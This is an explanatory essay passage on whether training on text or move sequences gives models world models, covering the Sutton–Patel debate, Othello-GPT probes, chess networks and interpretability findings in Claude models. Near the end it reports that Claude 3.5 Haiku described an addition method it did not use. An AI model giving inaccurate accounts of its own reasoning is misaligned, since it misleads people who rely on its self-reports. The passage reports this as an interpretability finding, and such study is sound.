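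Patel objected that a language model does make predictions, since anyone can ask it how a user is likely to respond and get an answer. Sutton replied that the model will not be surprised if the user responds differently, because it does not change as a result. Patel then pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem may notice that its approach is wrong and start again. A model can adjust to new text while working on a problem, but its parameters stay the same, and Sutton is asking for learning that lasts.

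In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, written the following month, Patel argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes only one token long, where the reward depends on how well the model predicted the token. This is a fair description of how the parameters change, but it doesn't refute Sutton's third step. The training text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts, so the model never learns what its own words would have led to.

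Patel's better argument is against the fifth step. He says what matters is whether pretraining helps a system start learning from ground truth, whether its result is called a world model or only a model of people. Pretrained models have since learned, through reinforcement learning, to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems and write working software. He thinks no model could have learned this from a random start.

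When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero had wins and losses to learn from on its first day. Now suppose a language model receives a reward only for one particular answer, ten tokens long. If it picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it will produce that answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it will never receive a reward. If pretraining has raised its chance of success to one in a hundred, it will soon have rewarded attempts to learn from.

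Patel compares human text to fossil fuel, an analogy he takes from a talk by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. He argues that nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, and that coal was a useful step between them. He adds that AlphaGo was superhuman even though its training began with human games. He concedes that Sutton has identified real gaps: models don't learn continually, they need enormous amounts of data, and the supply of human data is limited.

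Sutton makes an exception for mathematics. In his view, working out what follows from mathematical assumptions is computation, much like planning, and a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He contrasts this with the physical world, where consequences have to be learned. The exception greatly weakens the fifth step, at least for mathematics, because if a pretrained model can go on to pursue proofs, what it learned from text has served as a starting point.

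Part of the disagreement is about what intelligence is. Sutton said that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. Patel wanted to explain why people can go to the Moon when no other animal can. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that people in the Arctic could not have worked out by reasoning how to hunt seals and prepare the meat, and had to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but considered imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two had talked past each other because Sutton was thinking of infants and Patel of science and engineering.

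Sutton's emphasis has since changed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, his main complaint is that a language model's parameters never change while people are using it. He calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimates that the skilled use of language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He also says that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, although in practice researchers who valued existing knowledge have tended to neglect learning. Khurram Javed, who founded a company called Oak Lab with him, says they don't object to pretraining itself, only to stopping afterwards.

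Sutton now says games and mathematics are exceptions because people already know the rules. A Go program is given the effect of each move, and the proof-checking software Lean determines the effect of each step in a proof. He says no AI system has yet learned a model of its world and then planned with it. DeepMind's MuZero seems to be a counterexample, since it learned to predict the results of its moves in Go and in video games and used those predictions to search. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system has yet planned with abstractions it discovered for itself.

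### The medical report

In the second step of his argument, Sutton treats predicting what a person would say and predicting what will happen as separate tasks. If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example in which they are the same. A doctor writes that on the third day in hospital a patient became confused and developed tremors, and that the patient's blood ammonia level was found to be... The next word might be "elevated" or "normal". The doctor only has to write down a test result, but a model has to guess it from the rest of the report, which is harder.

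In the example, the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70%, "normal" 20%, and other words 10%. The report says "normal", so training slightly weakens whatever in the network favoured "elevated". One way to arrive at good probabilities is to consider what could have caused the symptoms:

p(word) = Σ p(cause, given the text so far) × p(word, given that cause)

Suppose the only possible causes are liver failure, which usually raises ammonia, and alcohol withdrawal, which usually doesn't. The prediction works out as follows, using invented numbers.

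| Cause | Probability of cause | "Elevated" | "Normal" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure | 75% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Alcohol withdrawal | 25% | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| **Combined prediction** | | **70%** | **20%** | **10%** |

If an earlier page records that the patient drank heavily until the day of admission, withdrawal becomes more likely. Suppose its probability rises to 80%. The probability of "normal" is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 65% = 53%, and the loss on that word falls from 2.3 bits to 0.9. Training therefore rewards a model for connecting the drinking with the test result, even though no one has told it about either disease.

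The example also weakens Sutton's fourth step. The word "normal" came from a measurement, which could contradict both the model's guess and the doctor's. Weather reports, football results and much other text record events in the same way. Where writers report only what they believe, the text includes their errors, so a model that correctly predicts a popular myth has learned about people and not about the subject of the myth.

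An incentive to track causes doesn't prove that a model does so. The model could get many reports right by associating particular words with "elevated". A harder test would use a distinction that word frequencies don't readily supply. People seldom write about improbable events, such as a surgeon operating by candlelight, or impossible ones, such as a surgeon operating on a shadow. A model that had learned only what people tend to write might treat both as unlikely text. If the internal activity of a model trained only on text differed reliably between the two kinds of event, that would be evidence that text can teach some of the difference between the improbable and the impossible. This evidence wouldn't by itself show that the model relies on the distinction when it writes.

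### Images, tools and action

Images supply some of the links between words and things that the octopus lacked. A model trained on captioned photographs of coconuts can connect the word with an appearance, and may then pick out a coconut in a new photograph. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to training on text, so it doesn't cover such a model. The model still doesn't satisfy Sutton, because photographs, like text, record what other people chose to capture.

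Computer scientist Peter Mawhorter (2026), in *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?*, observes that a real parrot can understand the word "cracker". The parrot knows what the word refers to, and its idea of a cracker is close enough to its owner's that the two can settle whether it wants one. It knows far fewer words than a language model, but it has eaten crackers, and its answer affects whether it gets another.

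Tools give a model something similar in a narrow domain. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message sees the result of its own action directly from the computer, not through a person's description, and can then correct the program. But unless developers also use the result for training, the model's parameters stay the same, and the lesson is lost once the text of the session is gone. Javed mentions the code editor Cursor as a partial exception, because its developers update their models with data from many users at once, but he wants a system that could learn something specific from a single user.

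Action also helps to separate causes from correlations. Suppose doctors give a certain drug mainly to their sickest patients. Reports will then mention the drug and the patient's death together more often than usual, even if the drug helps. A model trained only on these reports might classify the drug as dangerous, whereas someone who could decide at random which patients received it would discover that it helps. Text can pass on the results of such experiments, but only those that somebody has already carried out and described.

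Sutton and Javed's "big world" hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any system in it that no training could cover everything in advance. Some things are too particular for anyone to have written down, such as a new client's preferences or how to move one's own mouth. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but can't say which muscle movements will produce the word. Javed points out that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound.

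## Models trained only on sequences of moves

It is hard to measure how much of the world a language model has learned from ordinary text, because nobody can list all the facts behind a page of it. Board games avoid this problem because researchers know the rules exactly, can compute the position after any series of moves, and can train a network on nothing but lists of moves. They should therefore be able to use a game to test whether learning to predict the next token produces only a record of which tokens tend to follow which.

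Most of this research uses Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise. Two players, black and white, take turns placing a disc on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Suppose A4 is empty, B4 and C4 hold white discs, D4 holds a black one and E4 is empty. Black can play A4, which turns B4 and C4 black. If D4 were white, the move would trap nothing along that line and would be illegal unless it trapped discs in another direction. The written record of the move is only "A4", without the discs that changed colour. A disc may change colour many times, so finding the legal moves requires working out the position.

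### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (discs fill the four centre squares at the start). The network received only token numbers, so nothing in its input showed that A4 is next to A5, that there are two players or that discs have colours. It had eight layers and about 25 million parameters, all initialised randomly.

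The researchers trained one version on games from human championships and another on games in which a program played random legal moves. They then gave each version partial games it had not seen and checked whether the move it assigned the highest probability was legal.

| Training games | Number of games | Most probable move illegal |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0 | 93.29% |
| Human championships | about 112,000 | 5.17% |
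| Random legal moves | 20 million | 0.01% |

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network had memorised games. They removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded about a quarter of all possible games. They trained the network on 20 million of the others, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Because the board is symmetrical, the missing games are rotated or reflected copies of games that remained. But each square has its own token, so the network could have used this symmetry only if it had learned something about the board's layout.

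### Finding the board inside the network

The researchers then used probes, like those that had detected Go terms in Go networks, to look for the current position in the network's internal activity. For each square, a probe read the 512 numbers that made up this activity at a given layer and predicted whether the square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, was wrong about at least 20% of squares. A probe with an extra layer of its own was wrong about 1.7%.

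A more powerful probe might compute the position from traces of the moves instead of reading it from the network. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, which also passes on traces of the moves. That probe got 26% of squares wrong, so the trained network, not the probe, must have done most of the computation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probe had failed. The network classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than by colour, so a disc that stays the same colour changes category whenever the turn passes. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. These categories suit the game because the same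 rule then covers both players: a move is legal if it traps some of "yours" between two of "mine". The earlier probe failed because of the categories the researchers chose, which is a reason for caution whenever a probe finds nothing.

The result holds for several network designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board from the models' internal features with up to 99% accuracy. The features were very similar across models.

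### Changing the board inside the network

Probes alone couldn't show whether the Go networks used the concepts they contained, and the same doubt applies here. Othello-GPT could store the position as a by-product and choose its moves in some other way. To find out, Li and colleagues changed the internal board and watched what happened to the moves:

1. They gave the network a partial game and picked one square, such as D4 in the example above.
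2. They adjusted the network's internal activity, from the fourth layer onwards, until the probe reported a white disc on D4 instead of a black one.
3. They let the network finish its calculation.
4. They compared its favoured moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The list of moves given to the network stayed the same, so the network should now reject A4 if it used its internal board to make its prediction, and still favour A4 if it didn't.

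To score the result, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the network's most probable moves, and added up the illegal moves it had included and the legal ones it had missed. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler method:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the network's internal activity, v is the direction their linear probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change. They also tried removing a disc. The middle column below gives the unaltered network's errors when its predictions are judged against the altered board.

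| Change to the internal board | Average errors without the change | Average errors with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Disc changes colour, possible position (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Disc changes colour, impossible position (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc changes colour (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc removed (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move in the network's list takes the place of a legal one, so an imperfect list has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the list was perfect in at least 94% of cases.

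The strongest part of this evidence is that the network favoured the moves that would be legal even in the impossible positions. No legal sequence of moves leads to these positions, so they cannot have occurred in any training game, and a record of which moves usually follow which would not cover them.

Li and colleagues made many small adjustments guided by a complicated probe, which might have forced the network into the desired behaviour in some unintended way. Nanda's method, which adds one fixed direction per layer, is much less likely to do this. Still, both groups changed only one square at a time, and they had to intervene at several layers because intervening at only one layer had little effect.

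Li and colleagues used the same technique to find which squares affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always only the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. One would expect this of a network that had learned to predict good moves, since a good move depends on much of the board.

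### One rule or many patterns

Othello-GPT could use an internal board without having anything like the rule a person learns. Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, that it relies on many local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) give one of Lin's examples in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. A single neuron, a small computing unit in the network, follows roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs before the move, so the neuron must sometimes be wrong, and other neurons presumably correct it.

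Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity over 6,000 games. In one of the later layers, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

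They then tested whether particular neurons handle particular patterns. For each square, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, and switched off only the neurons that matched one of them. Outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its usual value in 34% of positions with the targeted pattern, but in only 8% of positions with the other pattern. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

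Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of this. If the network always worked out the position before applying a rule to it, the complete position should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. But from about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often appeared first. Most empty squares are playable late in the game, so a crude test of what surrounds a square may be enough to judge whether a move is legal. The network's internal board still mattered in these positions, since changing it reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to use several methods at once.

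The contrast between a rule and a bag of heuristics is less sharp in Othello because the rule for legal moves can be written as a list of patterns. Each pattern consists of an empty square, a line of one to six opposing discs and a disc of the player's own, and a move is legal if it completes at least one of them. Counting every direction and length, there are 960 patterns, an average of 16 for each playable square. A network that had learned all 960 would never make an illegal move, and a layer of 2,048 neurons could use a separate neuron for each.

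Unlike a person who knows the rule, such a network would still have to learn each pattern separately, so it could be perfect in one corner of the board and unreliable in another. It would also have no patterns for a 10 by 10 board, on which a person could play immediately. Yet the 960 patterns summarize 20 million games very compactly, and they hold in positions that nobody has ever played. This is a good example of what Freeborn calls fractured understanding.

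### Two sets of rules in one network

Human text follows many different conventions, and a language model has to work out which of them apply. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, built a small version of this problem by training networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.
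- Iago is ordinary Othello with the tokens shuffled, so that each square has a different name.

Each mixed network saw 20 million games of each type, and nothing in the data identified which game it was. The same moves can lead to different positions in ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip. Suppose a sequence is equally likely to come from either, and that it leaves ten legal moves in one and eight in the other. A move that is legal in both should get a probability of 0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/8, or about 11%, while a move that is legal only in the first should get 5%. Chawla and colleagues measured how close the networks came to these ideal probabilities:

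score = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

D is the divergence that pretraining reduces, P is the ideal probabilities, Q is the network's, and U gives every token equal probability. A network scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it guesses at random. All the networks scored above 0.98.

These networks mostly used one representation of the board for both games, although they could have learned the two games separately. During a game of a variant, using probes trained on ordinary Othello to change the network's internal board altered the predicted moves almost as effectively as using probes trained on the variant itself.

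In the network trained on Othello and Iago, the internal directions for the two games had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a rotation, which turns the whole set of directions without changing their arrangement, the similarity was 0.98. The same procedure gave only 0.68 for random directions. The network had therefore learned the same structure under two unrelated sets of names, and not just which tokens go together.

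The network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip processed the differences between the two games in a small part of its middle layers. Components there tracked the squares on which the games would differ and passed on information about which game seemed more likely. When a sequence fitted both games, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one game. Chawla and colleagues raised this share to 68% or cut it to 1% by adjusting these components. Adjusting a comparable component nearby had no effect.

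The network trained on Othello and DelFlank behaved differently. A DelFlank game hardly ever looks like ordinary Othello for long. Out of 20 million, about 19,500 could still be either game at the fifth move, and about 19 at the tenth. When the researchers gave the network longer sequences that fitted both games, probes recovered the Othello position with 99% accuracy but the DelFlank position with only 67%. The network didn't keep track of a second board, which would almost never have reduced the loss.

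These networks were small, and each learned from an equal mix of only two games. A language model may organise the many conventions of human text differently.

### Where the internal board fails

Choosing a legal move most of the time is easier than playing a whole game without a mistake. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sampled 1,000 games, move by move, from the Othello-GPT trained on random games. Of these, 885 contained no illegal moves. That is about one illegal move in 500, higher than the earlier rate of one in 10,000 because sampling sometimes picks a move to which the network gives a low probability.

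Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into existing games to see how the network's internal activity changed. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: moving to an occupied square, moving to an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move legal only for the other player. A probe could tell legal from illegal moves 89% of the time. When classifying moves as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

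They found a weaker signal without giving a probe any labelled examples. After an illegal move, the network's internal activity tended to change less than usual from one move to the next. A measure based on this ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. It worked best for moves that trapped nothing (76%) and worst for moves to occupied squares (60%).

The network had trained only on legal games, yet it responded differently to illegal moves. This partly meets the first half of Haugeland's standard for playing chess, telling legal moves from illegal ones, but not the second half, refusing to accept illegal ones. Cao and colleagues don't claim that this difference in response affects what the network does next.

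Networks trained on human games do worse. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested both kinds of Othello-GPT in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). As Cao and colleagues describe the results, when two openings led to the same position, the version trained on championships would predict a move after one that it rejected after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, most of the games it produced became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

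The two versions differed in the amount of data as well as its type, with nearly 180 times as many random games as championship games. But random play also leads to strange positions that good players avoid. A network trained only on sensible games can do well using regularities that hold only in such games. Human text resembles the championship games in this respect, because people write with a purpose, though there is far more of it.

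In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York. The network gave valid directions, but the street map they implied was incoherent, and the network failed when the researchers forced it to take detours. A driver who knows the streets can work out a new route after a wrong turn. Giving valid directions for ordinary journeys doesn't require this ability, so it was poor evidence that the network had learned the map.

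In 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported a similar result in physics. A network trained on the orbits of planets predicted them well without learning the law of gravity. It may still have learned something about orbits, since Kepler also predicted them without knowing that law. But a system that has learned only the shapes of familiar orbits cannot work out how gravity would act elsewhere, for instance on a falling stone.

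Both results fit the findings about Othello. The interventions on Othello-GPT show that training on sequences can produce an internal model that a network uses, but accurate predictions on familiar sequences don't prove that a network has such a model.

### Knowing the rules and knowing how to play

The best version of Othello-GPT was trained on random games, in which nobody was trying to win, so it learned only which moves are legal. The study by Mészáros and colleagues lets us compare knowledge of the rules with skill. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to copy the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, in about 525 million positions. The network was given each position as text, so unlike Othello-GPT it didn't have to work out where the pieces were. The code didn't prevent it from choosing illegal moves.

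The researchers removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on these and several other kinds of unfamiliar position. The most extreme kind, which they invented, had 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks against a lone king.

| Positions | Legal move | Same as engine's first choice | Among engine's ten best |
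|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

On the crowded boards, the network still chose a legal move nine times out of ten, but it agreed with the engine only about as often as a random legal move would. If White has 70 legal moves, a random one matches the engine's first choice 1.4% of the time and is among its ten best 14% of the time. The network could evidently apply what it had learned about how knights and rooks move to these boards, but not whatever it used to choose good moves.

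Agreement with the engine is an imperfect measure of skill. A puzzle usually has only one good move, but a starting position has many, so a strong player might often choose a different opening move from the engine. On a board where White has a dozen extra pieces, many moves may win equally well. A move can also easily rank among the ten best at the start of a game, when there are at most about 20 legal moves. So the figures for different rows are not directly comparable, and 2.0% doesn't mean that 98% of the moves were bad.

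Complete games give better evidence. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. It still made legal moves 99.4% of the time in Chess960, so it placed lower because it chose weaker moves.

On Lichess, where the model played people and other programs, it had about the same rating in both forms of the game (1550 and 1571). The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces makes them play worse too, whereas Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both.

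The hardest test was Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network's training included no such board or goal. It chose legal moves 96% of the time but came last in a tournament against a version of Stockfish adapted for variants. It won 76 of its 500 games, more of them as Black than as White. Capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess, and the network's tendency to do so was also useful in Horde.

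The few illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles also suggest that the network learned the rules piecemeal. All four involved a pinned piece, one that may not move because that would expose its own king to attack. The network followed this rule in 338 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece, and it never moved a bishop like a rook in these puzzles. How a piece moves is the same in every position and comes up constantly, while whether it is pinned depends on several other pieces at once.

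### General language models at chess

Othello-GPT usually makes legal moves, although its training data did not include the rules of Othello. In 2025 Gary Marcus criticised general language models for making illegal chess moves even though they can recite the rules. We would conclude that a person who did this had memorised the rules without understanding them, like the student of Go who can repeat the sentence about two eyes.

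A language model learns to recite the rules of chess and to follow them from different training text. Thousands of web pages state how a bishop moves, but they don't explain how to keep track of every piece from a list of moves, which a model must also do to make a legal move in the middle of a game. Marcus's observation therefore shows that a model's statement of a rule is poor evidence that it can apply the rule. Predicting text can still teach a model to apply rules, as it has for networks trained on games.

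A small error rate can also look like complete ignorance. If a model chooses a legal move 99% of the time, it will make at least one illegal move in about a third of games in which it has 40 turns. A person who knows the rules would hardly ever make an illegal move. But a model with no information about the position could not choose legal moves that often.

Some general models have played quite well. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, note that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, reliably produces human-like moves, although as far as they know nobody trained it specifically to play chess. Users get a move by giving it the game so far in standard chess notation and having it continue the text. This method doesn't work with OpenAI's chat models, such as GPT-4, so a chat model's poor play may be partly due to how people ask it for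 a move. These observations, like Marcus's, are of older models.

The same paper describes Allie, a chess program that started from the parameters of GPT-2, a model pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers replaced its vocabulary with chess moves and trained it further on 91 million games between people on Lichess. It learned to predict people's moves about as well as GPT-3.5, with far fewer parameters. It also learned to estimate who would win, whereas AlphaGo's value network had memorised the games instead when trained on 160,000 human games. With a small amount of search added, Allie played about evenly with opponents rated 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, though the only games it had learned from were played by people.

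Mészáros and colleagues' design suggests that researchers could investigate why a general model makes illegal moves by giving it the position of every piece instead of a list of moves. If the illegal moves disappeared, the model must have lost track of the board. If they continued, it had not learned to apply the rules it can recite.

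## What has been found inside large language models

To look for a board inside Othello-GPT, researchers had to check 64 squares, each in one of three states. Nobody has a similar list of what to look for in a model trained on a large part of the internet, so researchers have to discover what the model represents before they can study how it uses those representations.

### Features

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that a language model represents far more things than it has neurons. Its activity at any layer is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that represents one thing across many wordings. The further the activity lies in that direction, the more active the feature is.

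Such a space has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost perpendicular. Two features that overlap interfere slightly with each other, but this does little harm if texts seldom involve both. For instance, a passage about the Eiffel Tower rarely mentions quantum physics.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity in the model's middle layer as a sum of features:

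x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activity, b is a constant, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero if the feature is inactive. Training reduced this quantity:

loss = (squared error in reconstructing x) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features but used fewer than 300 for an average token. The researchers didn't specify the features in advance. They worked out what a feature stood for by reading the passages that activated it most strongly.

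### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz apply their three tests for a concept to this feature: sensitivity (the feature responds to the bridge however a text describes it), specificity (it is most active only when the bridge is present) and causal effect (changing the feature alters the output to match).

To check sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The feature was, on average, the most active one in each passage. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on activity from text. This was a spot check, and the researchers say they found it hard to measure sensitivity rigorously.

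Templeton and colleagues tested the specificity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations matched its description. The strong activations all matched well, but weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the feature's name is misleading because most of its activations are on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues answer that the strongest activations affect the output most. The name therefore describes the feature well only when the feature is strongly active.

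"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether features have a causal effect by steering, which means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. When the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was held at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, but the value was far outside the normal range, and a feature that only made words about the bridge more likely might have had a similar effect.

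Features for computer code give better evidence. One was active when a program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not when English directions contained the same misspelling. It was also active for other errors, such as division by zero. When the researchers increased its activity, the model predicted an error message for a correct program. When they reduced it, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault.

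A second feature was active for functions that add numbers, even one that did so only by calling another function. The researchers increased the feature's activation while the model read a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

Switching a feature off avoids the problem of unnatural strength. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how this changed the probabilities of "sad" and "happy". The two features that most favoured "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, and neither simply detected the word "alone".

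### Intermediate steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

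The researchers found that the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not have produced that answer. But Haiku also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so it used a shortcut alongside the two steps through Texas.

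The model also shares much of its machinery between languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual in this task, 20 were active in all three versions. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question each time. They had to raise the replacement features to about four times their natural strength for this to work.

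### Adding on a clock

Freeborn's small network went through grokking, a change late in training from memorised answers to a general rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule a similar network had learned. According to Beckmann and Queloz, this second network had a single layer and learned only modular addition, the same task as Freeborn's. Numbers wrapped around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock.

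One way to add 8 and 7 on a clock is to turn each number into an angle. An hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. A full turn ends where it started, so there is no separate step for subtracting 12.

The network represents each number by the position of its point on the circle. On a clock face with a radius of 1, the cosine of the angle is the point's height above the centre, and the sine is its distance to the right. The network combines these using two formulas from trigonometry:

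cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 8 o'clock the cosine is −0.50 and the sine is −0.87. For 7 o'clock they are −0.87 and −0.50. The formulas give a height of 0 and a rightward distance of 1, the position of 3 o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well, so the network repeats the calculation on circles where consecutive numbers are separated by a larger angle. The table shows the scores for 8 + 7 when an hour is worth 30, 60 or 90 degrees.

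| Possible answer | 30° an hour | 60° an hour | 90° an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| 7 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A faster circle separates 3 from 4 more clearly but makes 3 harder to distinguish from a number further away. Nanda's network used five circles of different speeds, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

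The researchers also found out what happens during grokking. At various points in training, they measured the network's performance with the parts that did the circular calculation switched off, and again with only those parts left on. The circular method formed gradually, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new examples jumped only when the penalty on large parameters removed those answers, after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data.

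This network is one of the few whose whole method researchers can explain. But it only added numbers modulo 113, and the penalty always pushed it towards a simpler solution. A large language model has many other things to learn and much more room to store what it memorises.

### How large models add ordinary numbers

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses at least two paths at the same time. One path approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds only the exact last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

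Haiku has memorised the sums of single digits, as people do, but not the whole answer to a longer sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appears in very different texts. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped to predict the end time of an observation that began at minute 6, after earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

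They also asked Haiku how it had found that 36 + 59 is 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method, only the same approximate and exact paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but developed its own method of adding through whatever changes to its parameters improved its predictions.

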